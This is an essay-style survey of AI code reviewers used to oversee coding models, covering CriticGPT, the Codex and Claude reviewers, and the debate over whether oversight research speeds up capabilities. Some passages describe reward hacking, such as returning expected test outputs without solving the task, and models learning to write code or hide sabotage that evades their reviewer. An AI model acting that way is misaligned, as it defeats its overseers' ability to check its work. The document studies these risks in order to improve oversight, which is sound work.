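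The argument about AI laboratories doesn't depend on the industry figure. Anthropic also uses Claude to run experiments, prepare training data, and automate evaluations and safety audits. A bug in an evaluation could make a dangerous model look safe, and the evaluation would give no sign of the mistake. Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 30,000 agents at a time were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform in August 2026. Anthropic screened every action before an agent carried it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. People could not have read all of that work.

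Human review is already holding up software teams. Developers usually submit their changes as a *pull request*, which someone is supposed to review before the changes are merged into the main codebase. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from 718 firms to compare those that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding agents increased the lines of code that firms added by 30% and the number of pull requests by 23%, but the study found no statistically significant increase in finished work. Reviews took longer, and more of the changes needed revision.

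On GitHub, the main site where developers share code, AI now does much of the reviewing too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares agent-written and human-written pull requests in the same projects. About 71% of the agent-written ones had a recorded review. Of those, 58% had comments only from AI and 8% only from people. Overall, about 30% of agent-written pull requests had a recorded human review. The true figure may be higher, because a person can read a change without commenting. But 26% of the comments people left on agent-written pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on human-written ones.

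### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (June 2024) explained that the company first met this problem among ChatGPT's raters, who were finding the model's mistakes harder to spot. OpenAI responded with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes critiques of other models' answers. McAleese and colleagues trained it mostly on programming questions and answers from ChatGPT's training pipeline.

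The researchers began by having contractors put bugs into ChatGPT's answers. In one example, the user asked for a Python function that makes a list of *n* lists. The original answer, `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, creates *n* separate empty lists. A contractor changed it to `[[]] * n`, which looks like a shorter way to do the same thing but repeats a single list *n* times, so an item added to one appears in all of them. The contractor then described the bug as if they had caught it in a review. To keep the bugs subtle, the researchers asked contractors to check that a model critic missed each one at least once in three attempts, but did not strictly enforce this.

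The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered program, three from models and one made from the contractor's own description. The contractor rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it mentioned the inserted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, whether it contained a nitpick or an invented problem, and how good it was overall. A contractor might not know whether an obscure claim about an unfamiliar library was true, but could easily tell whether a critique mentioned the bug they had just inserted. Contractors agreed with one another much more often about whether a critique mentioned the inserted bug than they did on the other ratings.

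The researchers used these ratings to train a *reward model*, which predicts how highly a person would rate a critique. They then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Critics trained without the inserted bugs did much worse in automated tests. McAleese and colleagues suspected that contractors' disagreements over unaltered programs had produced a worse reward model.

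The last component was a search that could make critiques more or less thorough. Each critique consists of passages quoted from the program, with a comment on each. In every round, the search forced CriticGPT to begin another quotation, generated four possible continuations of each critique it was working on, and kept the two that the reward model scored highest. Four rounds produced 28 critiques, because the first round had one starting point and the other three had two. The search then chose the critique with the highest value of

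reward-model score + *m* × number of quoted passages

where *m* is set by hand. Suppose one critique has a reward-model score of 2.0 and two comments, and another has a score of 1.4 and four comments. If *m* is 0.1, the shorter critique wins by 2.2 to 1.8. If *m* is 0.5, the longer one wins by 3.4 to 3.0. Longer critiques catch more real bugs but also raise more false alarms. The researchers chose a setting that produced four comments on average for most of their tests, but they did not know which balance would help raters most.

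### What CriticGPT caught

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on bugs that contractors had inserted on purpose and on natural errors that ChatGPT had made and a rater had already caught. The natural errors were therefore more realistic, but also easier to find.

On the natural errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human-written ones 63% of the time and to ChatGPT's critiques 63% of the time, so OpenAI's announcement and the paper's abstract can give the same figure for different comparisons. On inserted bugs, contractors preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time.

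CriticGPT also caught many more inserted bugs than the paid reviewers did, but so did ordinary ChatGPT. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each program and could run the code. McAleese and colleagues attributed the reviewers' poor results mainly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries and to the difficulty of the bugs. A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the right one, so some of the models' lead came from writing more. But contractors had deliberately looked for bugs that a model critic sometimes missed, which should have made the test harder for models.

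The researchers also estimated the effect of the specialised training by training critics of several sizes and extrapolating from the results. They estimated that ordinary ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times more pre-training compute (the computing used in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text) to miss as few inserted bugs as CriticGPT did without the search. McAleese and colleagues called this a naive estimate, and it applies only to inserted bugs, which closely resemble CriticGPT's training data. Without the search, CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, and its critiques of natural errors could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's. The 30-fold figure therefore reflects specialisation in one kind of bug more than ability to review code in general.

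In another test, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They deleted comments more often than they added them. The resulting critiques were more comprehensive than those people wrote alone and contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own. Other contractors preferred the team's critique to an unaided person's 60% of the time, about as often as they preferred CriticGPT's own (63%). People were therefore more useful for removing invented bugs than for finding bugs the model had missed.

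### A method for tasks without tests

CriticGPT is a poor example of researchers choosing code because a computer can grade it. The researchers wanted a method for long, open-ended tasks with no ground truth, so they did not score CriticGPT by running programs. They used code with inserted bugs, which gave them known faults, and a person read each critique to decide whether it described the inserted bug. The same procedure could work on a legal brief or a research plan if somebody could insert a convincing flaw.

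In a side experiment, the researchers did use tests, and the results were mostly negative. They collected pairs of solutions to programming contest problems, one that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the right one and could not run the code. Critiques from an early GPT-4-sized critic, without the search, made no significant difference. The researchers suspected that the critic had too little compute, since they had sampled ChatGPT many times to get a correct solution but produced only one critique of each.

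McAleese and colleagues also tested Leike's worry that an assistant might learn to detect tampering instead of flaws. They trained models to tell altered programs from unaltered ones. Small models struggled, so the alterations were not obvious. But accuracy rose steadily with model size, so a model as large as CriticGPT might still have detected traces of the editing.

OpenAI also tested CriticGPT on answers that a rater had given top marks, most of which did not involve code. If CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found something that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated top-marked answers without a critique, only 6% got similarly low ratings. This comparison probably overstates how much the critiques helped people, because CriticGPT had already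 selected the first group as suspicious. CriticGPT still found hundreds of errors that the original raters had missed, mostly outside the kind of work it had trained on.

McAleese and colleagues acknowledged that they had used only short programs, with no multi-file projects, and had not studied bugs spread across many lines. CriticGPT still often invented bugs, and OpenAI acknowledged that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after reading about them. A larger gap is that nobody trained a new model on the improved ratings to see whether it wrote better code. The researchers thought this too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would produce better training data, though they conceded that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own. They also noted that strong bug-finding tools could help attackers who have a program's source code, but did not think CriticGPT was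 good enough to change the balance in cybersecurity.

### From critic to code reviewer

OpenAI announced in 2024 that it was beginning to integrate critics like CriticGPT into its raters' work. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* presented a product that reviewed software developers' code as part of Codex, the company's coding agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues published a fuller account that December in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025). The team considered CriticGPT, which Trębacz had also worked on, an influence on its methods but not suitable for practical use.

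CriticGPT's input was a question and a short program. A reviewer of real software has to know how a change affects code elsewhere, and often cannot tell this from the *diff*, the list of lines added and removed. The Codex reviewer can therefore search the whole repository, which holds all of a project's code, and run the program and its tests. When OpenAI gave GPT-5 these abilities, the model caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms, and further training for code review improved it again. In the hospital software, such a reviewer could find that a function now returns a dose in milligrams while a distant part of the program still expects micrograms.

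OpenAI trains this reviewer separately from the automated checkers it uses to train coding models. A checker used in training can be oversensitive, because a false alarm doesn't interrupt anyone's work, while a missed mistake could reinforce bad code. It may also have extra information about the task, whereas a reviewer for developers usually has to infer what the programmer intended. If that reviewer is wrong too often, people stop reading its comments. Using one system for both jobs also creates the risk that a coding model rewarded too strongly for satisfying its checks will write overcautious or oddly stylised code, which frustrates users and is harder to review.

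### When a comment is worth making

Trębacz and colleagues use an expected-value formula for deciding whether the reviewer should make a comment:

value = *P*(correct) × *C*(saved) − *C*(verification) − *P*(incorrect) × *C*(false alarm)

*P*(correct) is the probability that the comment is right, and *P*(incorrect) that it is wrong. *C*(saved) is the loss that a correct comment prevents, *C*(verification) is the effort a person spends checking the comment, and *C*(false alarm) is the damage that a wrong comment does. Here are four possible comments on the hospital software, with invented values for the *C* terms in hours of work.

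| Comment | *P*(correct) | Saved if correct | Checking | False alarm | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dose is rounded at the wrong step | 0.70 | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 6.2 |
| A variable has a misleading name | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 | −0.2 |
| A monthly report might crash | 0.10 | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 |
| A patient might get two doses | 0.10 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 1 | 98.6 |

The comment about the variable name is almost certainly right, but it isn't worth making because reading it takes more time than it saves. The last two comments are equally likely to be wrong and differ only in their stakes. Setting the value to zero gives the lowest probability of being right at which a comment is worthwhile, (*C*(verification) + *C*(false alarm)) / (*C*(saved) + *C*(false alarm)). This is about 14% when 10 hours are at stake and about 0.15% when 1,000 hours are.

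The formula is only as good as the costs put into it. Trębacz and colleagues write that they made "an opinionated guess" about the balance between finding bugs and avoiding false alarms, and they let developers adjust it with instructions. Their choice to favour fewer false alarms makes sense for everyday bugs but is harder to defend for sabotage, which they also mention as a risk. A single missed case of sabotage could do great damage, so an overseer might willingly check hundreds of false alarms to find it.

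### Why OpenAI wants developers to like the reviewer

OpenAI defends this choice by arguing that "safety requires adoption". Developers will bypass a slow or noisy safeguard, however good it is at finding bugs, so on this argument making the reviewer pleasant to use is part of making it safe. For example, if a reviewer finds 80% of serious bugs but raises so many false alarms that developers read only half of its comments, it stops about 40% of serious bugs. That is fewer than the 60% stopped by a reviewer that finds only 60% but has all its comments read.

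Everyday use of the reviewer also provides evidence that a laboratory test can't. Trębacz (2025), in a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, reported that even very experienced engineers found it hard to judge comments on code they didn't maintain. Trębacz had sometimes thought a comment on old code was wrong, then found after an hour's work that it was right. When developers use the reviewer every day, OpenAI can see which comments they act on and use their responses for evaluation and further training.

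By that time, the reviewer covered every pull request in OpenAI's internal repositories. It also handled more than 100,000 external pull requests a day in October 2025, and over 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive. Authors at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely by itself in the cloud.

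These figures show that developers used the reviewer and often found it helpful. They don't show how many bugs it missed. An author may also change correct code to satisfy a mistaken comment, or ignore a correct comment. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer changes needed bug fixes after being merged into the main codebase, which is closer to the outcome that matters, but they don't give a number. OpenAI could learn more by inserting bugs into a small sample of real pull requests, as it did for CriticGPT, and removing them before release.

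There is also some tension within the adoption argument, because developers may adopt a reviewer for catching serious bugs or for rarely interrupting them and letting them ship faster. The second reason makes commercial sense, but such a reviewer doesn't necessarily make the software safer. It could also speed up the development of coding models without overseeing them well.

### Reviewers in 2026

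Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reported that code output per engineer had grown by 200% in a year and that many pull requests were getting only a quick skim. In March 2026, the company released a reviewer in which several agents look for bugs in parallel, try to confirm each one, and rank them by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes and generally costs $15–25. The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company began using the reviewer. In one case, the reviewer warned that a routine-looking one-line change would stop a service from authenticating its users, and the engineer admitted that they wouldn't have noticed.

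Anthropic's engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. That is impressive if they checked all of them, but an engineer may ignore a doubtful finding without marking it as incorrect. The increase from 16% to 54% also partly reflects how much the new system writes.

OpenAI found that its code reviewer did much better with written rules about a particular project. Srikanth (2026), in *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, gave the example of renaming a notification that another OpenAI product relies on. The change looks like harmless tidying and the program still compiles, but the other product stops receiving the notification. In tests with known violations, reviewers with the rules made 98% of the required findings, compared with 58.3% without them. Similarly, Guo and colleagues' models caught every omission once somebody named the missing piece. However, a team can write rules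 only for dangers it already knows about.

The evidence from open-source projects is less encouraging. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) covers 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects. Developers adopted only 16.6% of the code suggestions that AI reviewers made, significantly less than the share they adopted from human reviewers. This figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 52.7%, because a developer can respond to a comment without using the code it suggests. The gap may also reflect differences between the tools.

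*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.02 million pull requests from 207 projects. In two of the three adoption patterns it identified, AI agents were associated with faster decisions but not with better review quality. The study measured quality by warning signs in the review process, such as changes of more than 500 lines or an author who repeatedly relies on the same reviewer, and did not count the bugs that got through. Agents also tended to review larger changes, which may account for some of the warning signs. The results give reason to doubt that faster review is better, but they don't establish that AI reviewers let more bugs through.

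### Over-reliance and shared models

Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk", because a team may start treating a review without complaints as a guarantee. Trębacz said in the talk that people at OpenAI had already begun to rely on the reviewer this way, although the problem was not yet large. In September 2025, OpenAI advised using Codex as an additional reviewer, not a replacement for people. Srikanth gave much the same advice in July 2026. By then, weekly pull requests at OpenAI had more than doubled since the last quarter of 2025.

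One of OpenAI's own teams had already gone further. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an internal product with about a million lines of code, none written by hand. A team that began with three engineers had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests in five months. Human review was optional, and agents did almost all of the reviewing. The engineers still set priorities and checked results, and Lopopolo cautioned that the approach depended on the project's particular structure and tools. Mistakes in this internal experiment were easy to correct, but using the same arrangement for hospital software would be reckless.

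An overseer may also share the weaknesses of the model it oversees. OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write and review code, so the reviewer may miss the same kinds of mistakes the writer makes. Trębacz and colleagues also worry that the model could learn to write code that avoids its own checks. They can't measure this directly, so they compare how the reviewer performs on code from Codex and code from people, and conclude that it remains "similarly effective" on both.

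Their figures are a little less reassuring than that. Authors changed their code after 46% of comments on pull requests written by Codex, compared with 53% for those written by humans. In a separate test on known bugs, the reviewer found a substantial share with much less compute than writing the code had taken, but it consistently found more in human-written code. When the researchers reduced its compute, its performance fell faster on model-written code. Codex may make different or subtler mistakes, and the test included only bugs that people had already found. But a reviewer with the same blind spots as the writer would also produce this pattern.

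The arrangement is common outside OpenAI. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found 248,641 agent-written pull requests on GitHub that an identifiable AI product had reviewed. In 84% of them, the product that wrote the code also provided at least one review. The share was 54% for OpenAI's Codex and 96% for GitHub's Copilot. A product can run on more than one model, so these figures don't show how often a model reviewed its own work.

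The way developers ask for a review also affects how lenient it is. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) found that models rated their own code too favourably when they judged it in the conversation where they had written it. The effect was much weaker when they judged the same code in a new conversation, and telling a model that it was the author made little difference. Developers can therefore avoid much of the problem by starting a new conversation for the review.

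Models don't seem to have a strong general preference for their own code. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), models chose between two solutions without being told who had written them. The only clear case of self-preference was Claude Haiku choosing its own code over DeepSeek's, and removing differences in style eliminated it. But these experiments don't test what happens when training rewards a model for getting code past its reviewer. Reviewing the code in a fresh session wouldn't help if the model had learned to write bugs that its reviewer doesn't catch.

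## The objection that oversight research on code advances capabilities

A reviewer that finds more bugs is useful to anyone who writes software, including the companies that train coding models. Some safety researchers therefore worry that work on overseeing code causes *capability spillover*, where research intended to make models safer also makes them more capable. Code worries them more than most tasks because AI companies use coding models to build their next models.

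### From a better reviewer to less time

The objection is a chain of claims, and people who reject it usually reject only one or two of them.

| Claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Oversight research makes verdicts on code more accurate | Empirical |
| More accurate verdicts give developers a better training signal | Empirical |
| The better signal produces better coding models than developers would otherwise have had by then | Empirical, but nobody can observe what would otherwise have happened |
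| Better coding models speed up AI research | Empirical |
| Faster AI research leaves less time for safety work before dangerous systems arrive | Forecast |
| The lost time does more harm than the better oversight does good | Value judgement that depends on forecasts |

The claim about accuracy has the best evidence, from the CriticGPT results and some of the debate experiments. It's reasonable to expect that greater accuracy would improve the training signal, but the CriticGPT project didn't go on to train a new model, so it provides no direct evidence of that improvement.

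The forecast about time depends on the kind of safety work. Suppose dangerous systems are 30 months away, and a technical safety project and a campaign for new laws each need 28 months. Both would finish in time. If better coding models make AI research 25% faster, the systems arrive after 24 months instead. The technical project may still finish in time, because the same models could also make it 25% faster, shortening it to about 22 months. The campaign would finish four months late, because better coding tools don't make legislatures move much faster.

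Someone who accepts all of this might still support the research, because they expect better oversight to prevent more harm than the lost months would cause. The people most troubled by the objection tend to share the premise of *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, that in some realistic scenarios humanity is killed or disempowered unless AI development slows enough to allow more time for research on alignment, which means getting a model to try to do what people intend. People who find those scenarios far-fetched have little reason to mind if coding models improve faster.

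### Capabilities externalities

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, by Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), is the best-known statement of the general worry. They use the term *capabilities externalities* for increases in a model's general abilities that are a side effect of pursuing a safety goal. They don't regard such increases as bad in themselves. A more intelligent model can avoid more accidents, but it can also do more damage if somebody misuses it or loses control of it, so the overall effect on safety is unclear.

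Hendrycks and Mazeika compare an existing model with two possible successors. In an example with invented scores, the existing model gets 50 on a safety test and 50 on a test of general ability. One research team's successor scores 60 and 50, and another team's scores 60 and 60. Both teams could report a ten-point gain in safety, but only the first has improved the balance between safety and capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to report both scores and to improve what they loosely call a safety-capabilities ratio, which is 1.2 for the first team's model and still 1.0 for the second's. They suggest that more cautious researchers should aim for almost no effect on general ability.

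Developers were using reinforcement learning to fit language models to users' preferences on tasks such as summarising, answering questions and writing code, and many people described this as teaching models human values. Hendrycks and Mazeika, whose examples include code generation, objected that training on these preferences can amount to making models smarter, because users prefer smarter models.

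Oversight of code fits awkwardly into their scheme because the same measurement can serve as both scores. If a reviewer finds 20% more bugs, that result can count as better oversight for a safety researcher and as a better product for a software company. The company can also train its coding model to satisfy the reviewer. Showing that only safety had improved would require a task on which a gain in safety is not also a commercial gain, such as finding sabotage that a model has deliberately hidden.

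### Safetywashing

A related charge is *safetywashing*, which means presenting ordinary progress as safety progress. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tried to measure how far safety tests allow it. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability and put them in a matrix *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each test, adjusted so that every test had the same mean and spread. They then found the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component, or PC₁. A model's capabilities score is its position along that line:

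capabilities scoreᵢ = (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation among the models. Finally, the researchers checked whether a safety test ranked the models in the same order as the capabilities score. A correlation of 100% means the two orders are identical, and zero means they are unrelated.

For scalable oversight, Ren and colleagues examined GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and QuALITY, a reading test used in many debate experiments. Scores on GPQA had a 77.7% correlation with general ability, and scores on QuALITY had an 88.8% correlation. Ordinary tests of ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so by this measure both oversight datasets were tests of ability. They concluded that many methods developed for scalable oversight tend to be "repackaged approaches to general capability enhancement".

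Ren and colleagues' results don't support that conclusion very well. They show only that a more capable model answers more GPQA questions. The debate researchers kept the models fixed and measured how much better a judge did after hearing a debate, not how well a model scored on QuALITY by itself. Ren and colleagues didn't correlate that improvement with anything. Their data also concern whether capability raises scores on safety tests, while the spillover objection is that safety research raises capability.

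Ren and colleagues answer the point about fixed models by arguing that such norms don't last. Once a test becomes popular, people want to raise the score, and using a bigger model is an easy way to do it. As evidence, they cite image recognition research, where later work drifted away from measures that controlled for general ability. This is a good reason to distrust a company that advertises a high GPQA score as safety progress, but a weaker reason to think that a debate experiment made any model more capable.

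The paper also describes a more direct argument, that scalable oversight is "late-stage capabilities" work. People's ratings are good enough to train today's models, but developers will eventually need feedback that is better than people can give, and oversight research aims to supply it. On this view, oversight researchers are solving a problem that capability researchers have yet to face. Ren and colleagues list this among intuitive arguments that they call dubious, and they give counter-arguments too. One is that without scalable oversight, nobody could be sure that superhuman models weren't writing subtly malicious code. They also give a rejoinder, that robust vulnerability detectors could check for such code instead. But a vulnerability detector is also a tool for overseeing code, and a developer could use it to train a coding model just as easily.

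Researchers can't avoid this objection by switching to another task, since QuALITY contains no code and had the higher correlation of the two. Code differs in its later effects, because a model that codes better can speed up AI research, while one that answers more questions about short stories does little to speed it up.

### The same obstacles on both sides

In 2026 the objection came up again when some safety researchers wanted to improve abilities that alignment research especially needs, such as philosophical reasoning, so that models could take over more of that research. Opponents replied that many of the same weaknesses hold back both alignment research and AI research. Today's models are bad at messy conceptual problems and unreliable where there is no ground truth, and fixing those weaknesses for alignment would probably fix them for AI research too.

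The opponents also doubted that a technique would stay confined to its original use. Asking a model to think step by step, which looked like a harmless way to get more careful answers, worked on many kinds of problems and helped lead to the reasoning models that companies now train. Better ways of judging code could spread in the same way, particularly if they also work on tasks without tests. An oversight method that applies more widely is more valuable for safety, but it can also speed up capabilities more.

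Proponents of this argument had in mind deliberate attempts to improve capabilities, so it isn't a case against all oversight research. They generally preferred direct work on alignment, which they expected to have smaller side effects, though they named reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as alignment work that had accidentally improved capabilities. Oversight of code is somewhere between deliberate capabilities work and direct alignment work, because its purpose is to control models but companies will pay for the result.

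### What secrecy would show

If companies thought oversight research gave them a commercial advantage, they might keep it to themselves. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* says restrictions on what staff could publish tightened around 2022, when companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI began to commercialise their products. *On closed-door AI safety research* cites several accounts of laboratories keeping some safety research internal, but says the reasons are uncertain and many may be innocent. One forum commenter guessed that scalable oversight makes up a large part of the laboratories' safety research and is useful enough for capabilities that they prefer not to publish it by default.

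The commenter is guessing from outside, and work can go unpublished for other reasons, such as the time it takes to write a paper. OpenAI has also published long accounts of both CriticGPT and its code reviewer. So the publication record is weak evidence that oversight improves models, though the commenter's reasoning is plausible.

Keeping oversight methods secret would also be a poor remedy for spillover. A company that withholds a method can still use it to train its own coding models, while its competitors lose any safety benefit the method would have given them. If that company is already ahead, secrecy may lengthen its lead without slowing it down. Publishing the method gives everyone both the safety benefit and the capability gains. Which option is better depends on whether one fears the leading company more than its competitors, and people who worry about spillover can disagree about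 that.

### Methods that pay for themselves

Many defenders of oversight research accept that it makes models more useful and count this in its favour. An *alignment tax* is the extra resources needed to build an aligned system rather than an equally capable unaligned one. If the tax is high, companies under pressure will avoid it. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) proposes looking for methods that make models both safer and more capable, since companies would adopt those without being asked. Its main example is RLHF, which made models less toxic and improved performance so much that every leading company adopted it. Anthropic reported in 2022 that its alignment training made large models more capable but made models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters less capable.

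This reply disputes the last claim in the chain, that the harm outweighs the good. Even a very safe method prevents no accidents if nobody uses it. *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* argues that, without regulation, cautious laboratories that adopt burdensome safety methods will slow down and fall behind reckless ones. OpenAI makes the same point on a smaller scale when it argues that developers will bypass an annoying code reviewer.

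The case for a negative tax also draws on a survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70% rejected the statement that people should not do alignment research that has some probability of advancing capabilities. But almost any research has some probability of advancing capabilities, so a person could reject the statement and still oppose a project that is likely to advance them a lot. The respondents also had an interest in the answer, since many of them presumably do such research.

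Readers of the post raised a better objection, that companies can often take the useful part of a method and leave the rest. In RLHF, raters reward answers for being helpful and for being harmless. A company that rewarded only helpfulness would probably get a more capable model than one that rewarded both, even though RLHF as a whole improves performance. The same could happen with code. Companies will pay for a reviewer that finds everyday bugs, because bugs cost them money. But they might drop checks for sabotage by their own models, because those checks cause more false alarms and slow down releases. Adoption of a code reviewer therefore helps safety only if companies adopt the part that reduces the risk.

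### Whether laboratories would have found the methods anyway

Another common reply is that safety researchers have little effect on the speed of AI progress. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, wrote that AI received tens of billions of dollars a year, about 100 times as much as the kind of alignment research the post recommended. An extra dollar for that research would therefore have to attract about $100 of new AI investment to speed up AI by the same percentage as it sped up the research. Cotra thought this unlikely, though not impossible, because investors were already enthusiastic, but conceded that exciting demonstrations were more likely to attract money than written arguments.

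Paul Christiano, who led some of the early work on RLHF at OpenAI, made a similar case in retrospect in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). Christiano argued that capability gains from safety research should normally be a small part of the total, because few people do safety research and they aren't trying to speed up progress. Christiano's "wild" guess was that this work in 2017–2020 accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent; 0.3% of four years is a little more than four days.

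A reader strongly disagreed. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and the reader attributed most of its success to RLHF. The reader estimated that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities. By Cotra's standard, that would be a disproportionate effect for any research programme costing less than $100 million. Christiano replied that the conversational format and easy public access mattered more, and that developers could have achieved much the same result by training a model to imitate good conversations. He also argued that the public was underestimating language models and would have realised this by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he added that the team behind ChatGPT would probably have built RLHF, or something equally good,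 without any help from safety researchers.

Both sides are guessing about what would have happened otherwise. But the reply has a problem even if Christiano's numbers are right. If a company would have invented an oversight method six months later anyway, the safety researchers who invented it first brought both the harm and the benefit forward by only six months. It is therefore inconsistent to dismiss the spillover because someone else was about to make the discovery, yet still count the whole safety benefit.

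Cotra comes close to doing this in her post. She defends the research as neglected, and suggests that without Christiano the world might have waited another year or so for a comparable paper on learning from human feedback. She also expects safety researchers to displace people who would have done similar work for profit, which limits the acceleration. Both claims could be true if safety researchers do a different version of the work, and Cotra argues that they would seek out hard tasks instead of easy ones, refuse to use the best available overseers, and look for methods that work across many subjects. A company that wanted a good coding model would hire expert programmers to rate it.

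Opponents in 2026 noticed the same tension. It is hard to maintain at once that a research problem is easy to make progress on, that it overlaps with capabilities, and that the companies have already done all the easy work. One reader of *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* disagreed with Cotra's conclusion, arguing that profit-seeking researchers will make better-than-human feedback a top priority when it becomes practical, so alignment researchers should leave it to them and work on something with fewer side effects. The post itself warns that the argument "if we don't, someone else will" deserves extreme caution, because an individual's refusal can sometimes help establish a norm.

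The claim that companies would make these advances anyway is more convincing for code than it was for RLHF in 2017. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell code reviewers and have strong commercial reasons to improve them. This also means that a safety researcher who only builds a better bug-finder adds less than before.

### Learning from real systems

Christiano also argued that researchers can't do much about difficult alignment problems until they have solved the basic ones on working systems. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought that training models on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had little interest in how it might eventually fail. Building RLHF let people study those failures. Debate and other schemes in which models help people judge need the same machinery. A safety community that avoided all useful work would also lack engineering experience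 when it needed it.

The first project in Cotra's plan was to have expert software engineers train a model to write short functions, then see whether people who couldn't program could train it equally well with the right help. Cotra thought this kind of practice would resemble the eventual problem of supervising models that know more than anyone.

Hendrycks and Mazeika reject the premise, arguing that many neglected safety problems don't require anyone to advance capabilities and that safety researchers who need a more capable model can wait for others to build it. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by the AI company Conjecture, argues that because money and prestige favour capabilities, people will find arguments for advancing them sooner than arguments against. Any one group can also act on such an argument without consulting the others, so Conjecture concludes that the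 case for advancing capabilities should be overwhelming, not merely plausible.

Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, known for its theoretical work on alignment, commented on Cotra's draft. Evan Hubinger worried that people trying to make a model useful for a particular job would spend most of their time on product engineering. Cotra suggested that having non-programmers supervise a coding model would be a good project. Hubinger replied that such tasks need some alignment work but also a lot of unrelated work, and he preferred to study how to get honest answers from models in general. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought sandwiching touched on interesting problems but was partly a request for a more capable system, made in the hope that the system would also be easier to align.

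Yudkowsky and Hubinger had objections but supported some of this work. Yudkowsky strongly agreed with Cotra that commercial developers were neglecting it, and wanted more projects like OpenAI's early research on learning to summarise from human feedback. Hubinger also liked that research, because its methods weren't specific to summaries and nobody was trying to turn it into a product. Their comments suggest a test for coding experiments. A study that shows how non-experts can supervise experts' work adds to our knowledge of oversight, whereas one that spends its budget on making a reviewer handle ten more programming languages is mostly product development.

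In the post, Cotra excludes making models larger, and says that a project probably doesn't count if a model can reach superhuman performance without human feedback or demonstrations. Training a coding model on rewards from automatic tests would fail that second condition. So the argument from practice supports research on human judgement of code, but it doesn't justify all work that improves a coding model in the name of safety.

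### The danger of poor feedback

The objection treats a better training signal as a source of risk, but a reply to *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research* argues that the risk comes from a poor one. If companies keep building more intelligent models but can train them only on results they can measure, the models will get better at producing those results by whatever means work. When the developers didn't want those means used, this is called *reward hacking*. For example, a coding model might recognise the test inputs and return the expected answers without solving the problem. If tests are the only source of reward, training reinforces this behaviour. An overseer who understands the program can reject it.

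The post had recommended that developers limit models to behaviour that people can competently judge without AI assistants trained to help them. The hospital in the earlier example would then not ask a model for several hundred thousand lines of software. On this view, scalable oversight looks "mostly like capabilities research", because its purpose is to make such requests feasible. The reply was that a model intelligent enough to be dangerous is dangerous whether or not anyone gives it complicated jobs, so any limit should be on building such models. Making a model of a given size more useful might even reduce the risk, because people will want trustworthy models to help them deal with untrustworthy ones.

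This argument seems right for coding models that companies already train on tests, since those models will improve anyway and a reward that is harder to cheat makes them safer at each level of ability. It is less persuasive where poor feedback is holding a company back. If nobody can judge whether a model has redesigned a training system well, a sensible company leaves the redesign to its engineers, but it may hand the job to the model once it has an overseer that seems reliable. Better feedback then creates a new risk as well as reducing an old one. The post adds that an AI assistant's assessment of a model can be trusted only if somebody has already made the assistant safe.

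### What remains in dispute

These exchanges reflect a deeper disagreement about whether faster progress is harmful at all. Cotra was not fully convinced that it is, since timing affects who holds power when the most important systems arrive. Christiano thought that slowing down early gains less time than it seems to, because companies start from a lower level of spending and catch up later, and that abrupt progress is more dangerous than steady progress. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* also expects more investment now to slow progress later, but strongly discourages speeding up AI agents to improve safety.

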